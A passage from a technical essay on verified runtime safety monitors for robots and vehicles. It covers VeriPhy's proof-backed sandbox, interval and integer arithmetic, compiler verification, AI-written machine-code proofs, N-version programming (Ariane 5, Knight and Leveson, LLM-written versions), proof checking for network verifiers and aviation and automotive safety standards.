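$$(d \ge \varepsilon V \text{ and } 0 \le v^+ \le V)\quad\text{or}\quad v^+ = 0.$$

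The plant monitor checks the physical system, which control engineers call the plant. After the robot has moved, it compares the new distance d⁺ and the elapsed time t⁺ with the inequality from the proof:

$$0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad d^+ \ge v(\varepsilon - t^+).$$

For instance, a tenth of a second after setting off at full speed, the robot must still have at least 3 centimetres left. The check fails if someone has pushed a box to within 2 centimetres of the robot, or if a control cycle took longer than ε. A stricter monitor could require the distance to be exactly d − vt⁺, but ordinary sensor noise would trigger it constantly.

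The plant monitor limits only how small the measured distance may be, so it can miss readings that are too large. The robot's laser sensor detects obstacles about 94% of the time. If it misses a wall 3 centimetres away and returns 200 centimetres, both monitors accept the reading, and the robot can travel another 5.5 centimetres before the next one, far enough to hit the wall. The proof rules out this collision only by assuming that the sensor is right.

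A program called the sandbox runs these checks in a loop. It gets a speed from the untrusted controller and applies it if the control monitor accepts it. Otherwise it stops the robot, a fallback proved safe in KeYmaera X. If the plant monitor's check fails, the world no longer fits the model, so no proof applies. The sandbox then exits the loop with an error message, and other code can try to recover.

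The control monitor would reject a very large number like the steering command in the Roborace crash, because the number is greater than V. It would accept a wrong speed within the limits, but the distance check has already established that any such speed is safe until the next run.

### Real numbers, intervals and "unknown"

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a computer cannot run ModelPlex's conditions as written because they use real arithmetic. VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval that has 32-bit integer endpoints. Bohrer and colleagues chose integers over floating point because embedded software already uses integers widely, all hardware supports them, and they make the proof simpler. Their robot measures time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so the product εV is 220 × 250 = 55,000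 micrometres, with no rounding.

As with the interval check by Autenrieb and colleagues, a comparison can be true, false or, if the intervals overlap, unknown. The sandbox treats "unknown" as a failure.

A version of the robot's check with an explicit braking distance shows all three results. If the brakes slow the robot at a rate B, it travels V²/(2B) after braking starts. With D as the distance to the obstacle itself, the robot may drive on if D ≥ εV + V²/(2B). VeriPhy's formulas have no division, so the program would check

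$$2B(D - \varepsilon V) \ge V^2.$$

Stopping from 25 centimetres per second in 2.5 centimetres corresponds to a B of 125 centimetres per second squared. Suppose the engineers know only that B is between 100 and 150, and that the sensor, like the real one, can be off by 3 centimetres.

| Distance reading | Range of D (cm) | Range of 2B(D − 5.5) | At least V² = 625? | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
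| 12 cm | 9 to 15 | 700 to 2,850 | True | Applies the controller's speed |
| 10 cm | 7 to 13 | 300 to 2,250 | Unknown | Stops |
| 4 cm | 1 to 7 | −1,350 to 450 | False | Stops |

The robot would be safe at 10 centimetres if the reading were accurate, so it may be stopping unnecessarily, but the sandbox cannot detect whether it is.

The intervals also handle overflow. In the robot's units, a reading of 75 centimetres gives an upper bound of 3,000 × 725,000 = 2,175,000,000, slightly more than a 32-bit integer can hold. Ordinary integer arithmetic would typically wrap round to a negative number. VeriPhy calculates in 64 bits first, detects the overflow and sets the upper bound to infinity. The lower bound is 1,330,000,000, above the required 62,500,000, so the answer is still "true".

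In their experiments, Bohrer and colleagues entered each sensor reading as a single number rather than a wide interval, and allowed for errors with a safety margin of about 3 centimetres. Sums and products of whole numbers this size are exact, so there was nothing to make the robot's check return "unknown". The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how often a robot with realistic intervals would stop unnecessarily.

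The proof about intervals is in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that Kohlen and colleagues later used for their model checker. If a formula evaluates to "true" or "false" in interval arithmetic, it has the same truth value for the real numbers inside the intervals. The theorem does not cover the result "unknown".

KeYmaera X cannot state such a theorem, because its logic has only real numbers. To connect the two systems, Bohrer and colleagues exported the proofs from KeYmaera X to a checker they had verified in Isabelle/HOL. The proofs in the paper run to about 200,000 steps. Checking them inside Isabelle/HOL would have taken days, but a compiled version of the checker took 6.5 seconds on the robot's proof. The safety proof is now wrong only if both systems have a fault that lets the same error through, or if one of the checker's arithmetic assumptions is false.

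### Compilation with CakeML

The sandbox is a short program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct in a third proof assistant, HOL4. The program calls six outside functions, which read constants, read the sensors, get a command from the controller, send a command to the motors, check whether to stop the loop, and handle a violation.

| Step | What the proof establishes | Proof assistant |
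|---|---|---|
| Model | The robot never reaches the obstacle if controller and physics behave as modelled | KeYmaera X |
| Monitors and sandbox | The same holds with any controller, as long as the plant monitor accepts each new reading | KeYmaera X |
| Proof checker | A formula it accepts is true, provided the arithmetic facts in the proof are true | Isabelle/HOL |
| Intervals | A result of "true" or "false" is also correct for real numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
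| CakeML program | The program does what the sandbox allows, until it stops or reports a violation | HOL4 |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the CakeML program | HOL4 |

A verified compiler cannot delete a safety check on the false assumption that some value never occurs, as GCC may do with tests for NaN. Integer arithmetic also doesn't depend on the processor setting that the networking library gevent changed.

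The compiler's theorem allows the program to exit if it runs out of memory, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will then stop. If the motors hold their last speed, they need a separate timer that halts them when commands stop arriving. The proof also doesn't limit the running time. The sandbox clears unused memory after every cycle to keep the timing predictable, and the plant monitor detects a late cycle after it has happened.

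### Tests on a robot and in simulation

Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the distance sensor, whose driver was written in Python.

A correct controller stopped the robot in time, so the control monitor did not need to intervene. A faulty controller then suddenly commanded full speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected the command. The robot began to stop about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and came to rest about 2.6 centimetres from it. The limit was 5.5 centimetres, but at full speed the robot covers about 5 centimetres between checks, so the first reading below the limit can be well below it. The robot also stopped before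 reaching an obstacle that moved towards it, and followed one that moved away.

In simulation, a controller commanded full speed from about 50 centimetres onwards, and the fallback took over just before full speed became unsafe. Large sensor disturbances set off the plant monitor, as did an obstacle that moved to cause a collision, but small disturbances did not. The paper's text reports that stopping then kept the simulated robot safe, which is inconsistent with the plot's caption, where a collision is attributed to the environment.

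The paper reports which runs triggered which monitor, but it gives no count of interventions and reports no repeated trials. The tests make it plausible that the sandbox doesn't interfere with a sensible controller, at least on a robot this slow, but they don't establish a false alarm rate. Bohrer and colleagues also generated sandboxes for a train controller and for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, but the experiments cover only the GoPiGo3.

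### The trusted base

The machine code is only as safe as the assumptions behind its theorem. The plant monitor checks some of them while the robot drives:

| Part | Assumption | What the plant monitor detects |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | Each reading is correct | Some readings that are too small, none that are too large |
| Motors and brakes | The robot moves at the commanded speed and stops within the margin | After a stop command, a failure only once d is below zero |
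| Physical model | Only the robot's own motion brings the obstacle closer | An obstacle that approaches too fast while the robot drives |
| Timing | The controller runs at least every ε seconds | A late cycle, after it has happened |
| Untrusted controller | It cannot change the sandbox's memory | Nothing |
| Processor | It follows the formal description of its instructions | Nothing |

The entry for brakes follows from the monitor's formula. When v is zero, the condition d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺) becomes d⁺ ≥ 0, so if the wheels keep turning after a command to stop, the monitor reports no violation until the robot has entered the last 2.5 centimetres.

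External C functions connect the sandbox to the sensors and motors. About 150 lines of HOL4 describe what these functions should do, but no proof shows that the C code matches this description. If a driver returned millimetres where the sandbox expects micrometres, every distance would look a thousand times too short and the robot would not move. An error in the other direction would make distances look too long, which would be dangerous.

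The proof tools are also part of the trusted base. The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL together have about 12,000 lines of code. Bohrer and colleagues also wrote a small parser and translated definitions from Isabelle/HOL to HOL4, both by hand, and an error in either could invalidate the guarantee about the machine code.

### NASA's monitors and later work

NASA's researchers kept floating point. Their tool PRECiSA calculates an upper bound on a program's rounding error and produces a proof of the bound that the proof assistant PVS can check. If the bound for the computed value of d − εV is e, a related technique replaces the test "at least 0" with "at least e", and "less than 0" with "less than −e". Between −e and e, the program issues a warning, which serves the same purpose as VeriPhy's "unknown". For the robot in single precision, e would be less than a thousandth of a millimetre, compared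 with the sensor's 3 centimetres.

Copilot, another NASA tool, is a language for describing what a monitor should watch. It generates C code that uses a fixed amount of memory, which suits aircraft computers. Engineers who use these tools have to work out the safety condition separately, whereas ModelPlex derives it from a proof about the motion. They also have to trust the C compiler, unless they use a verified one such as CompCert.

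VeriPhy's developers listed floating-point intervals as future work in 2018, but their later projects addressed other problems. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a project page, lists a 2019 paper on ground robots that follow waypoints, as well as a new logical foundation that supports a wider range of models. The newest related work, from 2026, concerns general software. It applies proofs directly to machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler, and AI writes most of the proofs.

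### What such proofs cost

Much of the work behind VeriPhy had to be done only once. It added about 7,000 lines to an existing Isabelle/HOL proof of 15,000 lines. The theorems about intervals and CakeML hold for every sandbox, so engineers working on a new vehicle need to supply only a model and its safety proof.

Without that kind of reuse, verification has taken a lot of work. Proving the 8,700 lines of C in the operating system kernel seL4 correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of C per person per year. If the work grew in proportion to length, a 300-line monitor would take one person about eight months, which an aircraft manufacturer could afford but most robot developers could not. The proofs for the compiler CompCert are eight times as long as the compiler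 itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change these costs because a language model can try again whenever the proof checker rejects a step. Work from 2026 supports this. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs by Claude, the company's AI model, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem did the work in a few weeks.

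The proofs started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on a stream of generated inputs to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. The proofs cover 239 of these programs, each running on its own as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a formal model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

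Numerical accuracy was not one of these properties. It could be checked only where a test happened to assert something about a numerical result. A library function that returned half the true braking distance would satisfy the property as long as it exited normally. So would one that returned NaN, since floating-point operations do not usually cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bug" for a violation of the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Most numerical errors in safety filters and verifiers are logic bugs.

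The proofs also depend on the deployment environment. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that the programs in Anthropic's study used musl, a simple C library, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc. Even a basic function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 branches in musl on RISC-V, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version that glibc selects for one recent x86 processor.

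Leip's team proved how a complete x86 program with glibc behaves from start to exit. The theorem assumes, among other conditions, the exact processor model of the team's test machine, because glibc chooses different code for different processors. Glibc also does this for some mathematical functions, so a similar proof about a numerical monitor would have to assume a specific processor or cover each version.

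In a still larger Google DeepMind project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) proved security properties of the messaging app Signal's unmodified protocol library at the level of ARM machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 30 times the length of the seL4 proof. To rely on the result, people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor's instructions and the properties to prove. These properties concern secrecy and authentication, so this proof does not cover numerical accuracy either.

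At this scale, proof length is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a monitor. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Anthropic could take its specifications from existing tests, but a braking monitor has no such source. Its specification has to relate a sensor reading to a distance in the corridor and include the robot's speed, the maximum length of a control cycle and the braking performance. AI can prove that the machine code meets this specification, but someone still has to measure the robot's 2.5-centimetre stopping distance.

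## Whether a safety monitor needs an independent implementation

A proof is one way to gain confidence in a monitor. An older way is to install a second monitor in case the first fails, but this protects the system only if the two rarely fail together. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a well-known case of a backup failing for the same reason as the original.

### Two identical units on Ariane 5

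The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. They had the same hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both stopped working about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The standby unit tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the processor raised an error and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required. One 72-millisecond cycle later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.

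The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, broke up and destroyed itself. As in the Roborace crash, the steering received the error as an ordinary number.

The software came from Ariane 4, which had a lower horizontal velocity early in its flight. The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had allowed Ariane 4's crew to restart the countdown quickly after a short hold. Engineers had found seven variables that could overflow in such conversions. They protected only four to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane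 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit with that trajectory on the ground.

The board traced the shutdown rule to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Duplicate components protect well against those, because two sound parts seldom break in the same fraction of a second. But identical programs given the same inputs make the same mistake at the same time. This is a common-mode failure, in which redundant components fail together from a shared cause.

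### The argument for independent versions

The obvious remedy is to have separate teams write the software. In N-version programming, N teams work from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on a fraction p of inputs, and they fail independently, the majority fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

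With p at one in a thousand, that is about three in a million.

A second team might have saved Ariane 5 by storing the number in a 32-bit integer. But that team would have worked from the same specification, which left out the trajectory and required a shutdown after any error, so it could have made the same mistake.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to use independently developed software versions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 families, although certification did not rely on them. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers, which help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor in their redundant computers.

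### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

The case for voting depends on the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson published the first rigorous test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that examines radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

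The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas the individual failure rates imply about 126 if failures are independent. That difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

In one shared numerical fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles, although the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, since a larger angle between 0 and 180 degrees always has a smaller cosine. But cosines barely change for angles near zero. The cosine of 0.001 radians is 0.9999995, so a comparison that treats numbers as equal when they agree to six digits cannot tell that angle from zero. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis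 rather than the specification. The fault seldom made the four versions fail on the same input, accounting for only eight coincident failures.

In another shared fault, programmers testing whether three points lie on a line checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did.

### The dispute over the experiment

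Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair.

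Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They conceded that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the programmers also did their own testing. The published papers on the six-version study report counts of faults but no test of whether failures coincided. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so few identical faults do not imply few joint failures.

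The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team tested 20 versions developed through a process close to the one the critics recommended, and found that these versions did not fail independently either.

The critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failing whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. They argued that a voter would detect such a disagreement. That may be a fair point for a program that calculates a steering angle, if the system can do something safe when no two answers agree. But a monitor usually outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so two monitors that are wrong about the same input will give the same answer.

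Voting did reduce failures in the experiment. Single versions failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while groups of three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed about once. *Modelling software design diversity* reports that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average gain guarantees little for any particular group.

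### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that versions can fail together even if their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on x. A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability p, the average of θ(x).

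Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta(X)^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta(X)),$$

because the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The variance is never negative, so the two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail independently only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur.

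*Modelling software design diversity* gives an example with five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ | θ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The average difficulty θ, weighted by how often each input occurs, is p = 0.0058. If the two programs failed independently, both would fail on the same input with probability p², or 0.000034. The joint probability is instead the weighted average of θ², which is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. When one program fails, there is a 64% chance that the other fails too.

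In this example, majority voting among three programs slightly raises the probability of failure over all five inputs, from 0.0058 for one program to 0.0063. This happens because, on an input that most programs get wrong, a majority of three is more likely to be wrong than a single program. For input 4, the probability rises from 0.7 to 0.784.

Two monitors that can each stop a robot miss fewer dangers than monitors that vote, because a danger gets through only when both fail. In the example, adding the second monitor reduces misses from 0.58% to 0.37%. But a false alarm from either one also stops the robot.

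### Different methods on purpose

If the same inputs are hard for everyone, the teams could use different methods, so that each finds different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. With difficulty θ_A for one method and θ_B for the other,

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A\theta_B]=p_Ap_B+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

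The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that 1% of inputs lie very close to the limit, where half of all floating-point monitors fail but no integer monitors do. Another 1% contain very large values, which overflow in half of all integer monitors but in no floating-point monitors. Each kind of monitor then fails on 0.5% of inputs, but a floating-point monitor and an integer monitor never fail together. Two floating-point monitors would fail together on 0.25% of inputs.

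*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the Eckhardt and Lee result is the worst case even when the covariance is positive, because θ_Aθ_B ≤ ½(θ_A² + θ_B²). The probability that two programs developed by different methods fail together is at most the average of that probability for two programs developed by the first method and for two developed by the second.

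A designer rarely knows the covariance, and measuring it takes a lot of testing. To be 99% confident that a monitor fails on at most one input in 1,000, a team needs about 4,600 representative tests without a failure. If two monitors each pass that many, a designer who assumes they fail independently would estimate a joint failure rate of one in a million. Confirming that rate directly would take about 4.6 million tests of the pair. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

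### Versions written by language models

For decades, cost confined N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models make programs cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment using the original specification, with AI agents in place of students. They tried 23 models in three programming languages each, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests.

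| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected with independent failures | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of a single version | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of a majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting helped them less. It cut the students' failures by a factor of about 18 and the agents' by a factor of three, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments generated their random inputs differently. Still, many of the agents' versions failed on exactly the same inputs, even when they were written in different languages with different companies' tools. Voting among three such versions prevents none of their failures. Much of the improvement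 came from outvoting one version that failed more than 10,000 times.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry calculation. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. If the given radius is 2, these versions wrongly report that the points do not fit.

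Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average across the groups they formed, 88% of the remaining programs passed every test in a problem's set. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they would have achieved if their failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

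The versions were most alike on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted value, and those inputs matter most for a safety monitor. Many of the twelve models were small or already old. Stronger models had more distinctive failures, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

Versions that take little effort to produce may be more useful for comparison before deployment than for voting. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 versions were right on every input, so comparing them with the others would have exposed the circle mistake. A developer could then correct one version and deploy only that. Comparison cannot find a mistake that every version shares.

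### Correct versions that disagree

Versions can also disagree when none has a bug. Suppose two monitors add risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and raise an alarm if the total is above 0.6. In double precision, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, which raises the alarm, but adding the last two first gives 0.6, which does not. Both programs follow the specification, and both totals are accurate to about 16 digits.

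*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that no method can guarantee agreement when versions compare the results of finite-precision calculations. Adding a tolerance only moves the point at which they can disagree. If the monitors ignore any excess of up to 0.001 over a limit of 0.6, they will still disagree when one calculates a total just below 0.601 and the other a total just above it. Extra digits make disagreements rarer, but two results can still fall on opposite sides of the limit.

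Knight and Leveson tried to avoid this problem in their experiment by giving every programmer the same function for comparing real numbers. An earlier study without one had run into spurious disagreements. The function helped, but it also caused the fault with the cosines, because it treated nearly equal values as equal. Ron and colleagues found a similar case 40 years later. One program compared the angle between two lines with a limit just below 180 degrees, and another compared the angle on the other side with a limit just above 180. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they gave different answers in borderline cases because the tolerance was proportional to the size of the numbers.

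A disagreement can outlast the borderline input that caused it. If only one of the two monitors switches to a cautious mode at 0.6 and stays there until someone resets it, they will keep giving different answers long after the risk has fallen.

One solution is to have a voter take the middle of three totals and then compare only that total with the limit. arc42's *N-Version Redundancy* warns that the voter then becomes a single point of failure, so it must be simple and verified.

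A system with a safe state can enter that state when its two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. The wing flap control system on the Airbus A310 disconnected if the results of its two programs differed by more than a threshold for a set time. The delay filtered out brief differences, but a monitor that needs to act within a few milliseconds may not have time to wait.

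### Two monitors with one library

Monitors written by separate teams may still depend on the same code. Suppose one team writes a monitor in C++ and another writes one in Python. Both monitors call LAPACK to solve a small system of linear equations and estimate how close a robot is to its limit. If a sensor fault puts a NaN in the matrix, the older LAPACK routine described earlier can return the ordinary numbers 0 and 0.5. Both monitors then compare 0.5 with a limit of 0.9 and report that the robot is within its limit, and a third monitor that uses the same library would do the same.

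Even a rare fault in a shared library can cause most of the joint failures of two monitors. If each team's own code fails independently on one input in 1,000, and the library fails on one in 10,000, both monitors fail together on about 101 inputs in a million, compared with one in a million without the library.

Using libraries with different names is not enough to make two monitors independent. OpenBLAS had copied its faulty NaN check from the reference LAPACK, so switching between them would have kept the bug. Monitors in the same process also share the processor's floating-point settings, which another package can change. Carnegie Mellon University (2024) lists common algorithms and common software and hardware platforms among the reasons versions fail together. A project should therefore compare all the libraries, compilers and processors behind each monitor, as well as the names of the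 teams.

### Checking a result instead of repeating it

A second program can check an answer without repeating the calculation, and checking is often easier than solving. To check a solution x of the equations Ax = b, the program multiplies A by x and compares the result with b. For 1,000 equations, this takes about two million arithmetic operations, while solving them takes nearly 700 million.

In the LAPACK example, the second equation has coefficients NaN and 2. A direct check calculates NaN × 0 + 2 × 0.5, which is NaN. A program that accepts an answer only when the error is at most some tolerance rejects this one. The check must do its own multiplication, because a library routine that skips zeros would lose the NaN again.

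Such a check tests whether the answer satisfies the equations, but an inaccurate answer can come very close to satisfying them. If one equation is 10⁻⁸ × x₂ = 0, the correct x₂ is 0, yet an x₂ of 0.1 misses the equation by only 10⁻⁹. A monitor that needs x₂ to two decimal places would have to bound the error in x₂ itself.

A checker also avoids much of the consistent comparison problem. Two optimisers may return slightly different safe commands, and a voter must then determine whether the difference matters. A checker like the interval test by Autenrieb and colleagues only has to test whether the command it receives is safe.

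### Proofs from a network verifier

When a neural network verifier finds a counterexample, it can output it for others to check. A report that a property is true is harder to check because it means that no counterexample exists. Running a second verifier provides limited evidence, since both can miss the same counterexample. In the tests by Szász and colleagues, all ten verifier configurations missed the same two triggers.

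Marabou, a verifier that splits a problem into cases and solves each with linear arithmetic, can instead produce a proof. In the earlier example of a small network, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). To prove that the margin is always positive, Marabou assumes the opposite, that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≥ 1.5, and looks for a contradiction.

If x is at least 0, the assumption becomes x ≥ 1.5. The input range gives −x ≥ −1. Adding the two gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false. If x is at most 0, the assumption becomes −x ≥ 1.5, and adding x ≥ −1 gives the same contradiction. The proof consists of the two cases and the weights used to add the inequalities in each case, which are all 1 here.

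If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some set of nonnegative weights will combine them into a contradiction. Finding the weights may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that no weight is negative, and that each weighted sum is a contradiction. If rounding caused an error in the verifier's proof, the sum will not be a contradiction and the checker will reject the proof.

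Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. They tested it on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and reported that it succeeded in almost all cases with minimal overhead. The first proof checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could in principle make rounding errors too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

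The number of cases can double with every neuron the verifier has to split, so proofs for large networks may be too long to store or check. The proof also covers only the network in exact arithmetic, unless the inequalities allow for rounding. If the verifier and the checker use the same faulty file reader, both will work on the wrong network.

### What safety standards require

Industrial standards treat trust in tools and independence as separate questions. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. Its companion, DO-330, sets out what qualification involves at each of five levels. A tool that generates code for the most critical software needs the strictest level, because it could introduce an error into the aircraft's software. A verification tool needs one of the two least strict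 levels, because the worst it can do is miss an error.

These rules favour small checkers because a large verifier would not need qualification if a qualified checker examined every proof it found. Qualification covers a tool only in a stated operating environment, so a new processor or library may require more qualification work.

Independence in DO-178C mostly means that, for the most critical software, someone other than the author must carry out many of the checks. The standard does not require several versions of a program. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, the standard's 1992 predecessor let a company offer diverse versions as an alternative to some other practices if it demonstrated the benefit.

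Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, the confidence required in a tool depends on whether a fault in it could introduce or hide an error, and on how likely other steps are to catch that error. The standard also lets engineers divide a strict safety requirement between two components and develop each less strictly, provided they show that the components are sufficiently independent. This includes looking for shared causes of failure. If two monitors used the same linear algebra library, engineers would need a good argument that the monitors were still sufficiently independent.

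IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, divides development tools into three classes. Tools in the first class cannot affect the final program, those in the second can miss a fault, and those in the third can introduce one. The techniques it recommends include a monitor on a separate computer and diverse versions of a program. It also requires assessors to be more independent when more of the safety depends on the system.

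Two documents from 2024 have begun to extend these rules to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, covers the use of conventional safety functions to supervise equipment that AI controls. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles and extends the requirements on tools to the software frameworks used to build AI models. A team that follows it would have to consider the effect of a silent bug in PyTorch, for example.

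### One verified monitor or two unverified ones

Two unverified monitors that share a specification can fail together because the specification or something else they share is wrong, or because both programs contain mistakes that matter on the same input. A proof that extends to the machine code, as VeriPhy's does, rules out the second cause. If the shared parts fail on one input in 10,000 and the programs are as reliable as those in the Eckhardt and Lee example, two unverified monitors fail together on about 38 inputs in 10,000, while a single verified monitor fails on one. The second unverified monitor has no offsetting advantage, because it does not protect against failures in the shared parts.

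This argument is stronger when AI writes the code, because programs from the same model tend to fail together, which weakens a vote between them. Machine-checked proofs do not have this problem, so one model could write both the monitor and its proof, provided that people check the specification.

A proof may cover less than its users assume, as with the Dafny certifier, but a second program written to the same specification would have issued the same false certificates. Murray found them by running the deployed network. A second safeguard is therefore most valuable when it depends on different assumptions from the first. *Modelling software design diversity* describes a common form of this, functional diversity, in which an aircraft measures its speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles.

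On VeriPhy's robot, the money would be best spent on a different kind of sensor. The robot's laser sensor sometimes misses a wall, and a second monitor that reads the same laser would miss it too, however different its code. An ultrasonic sensor with its own simple circuit for cutting power to the motors would not depend on the laser, the monitor's software or a linear algebra library, so it could stop the robot even if the proof's assumption about the laser were false.
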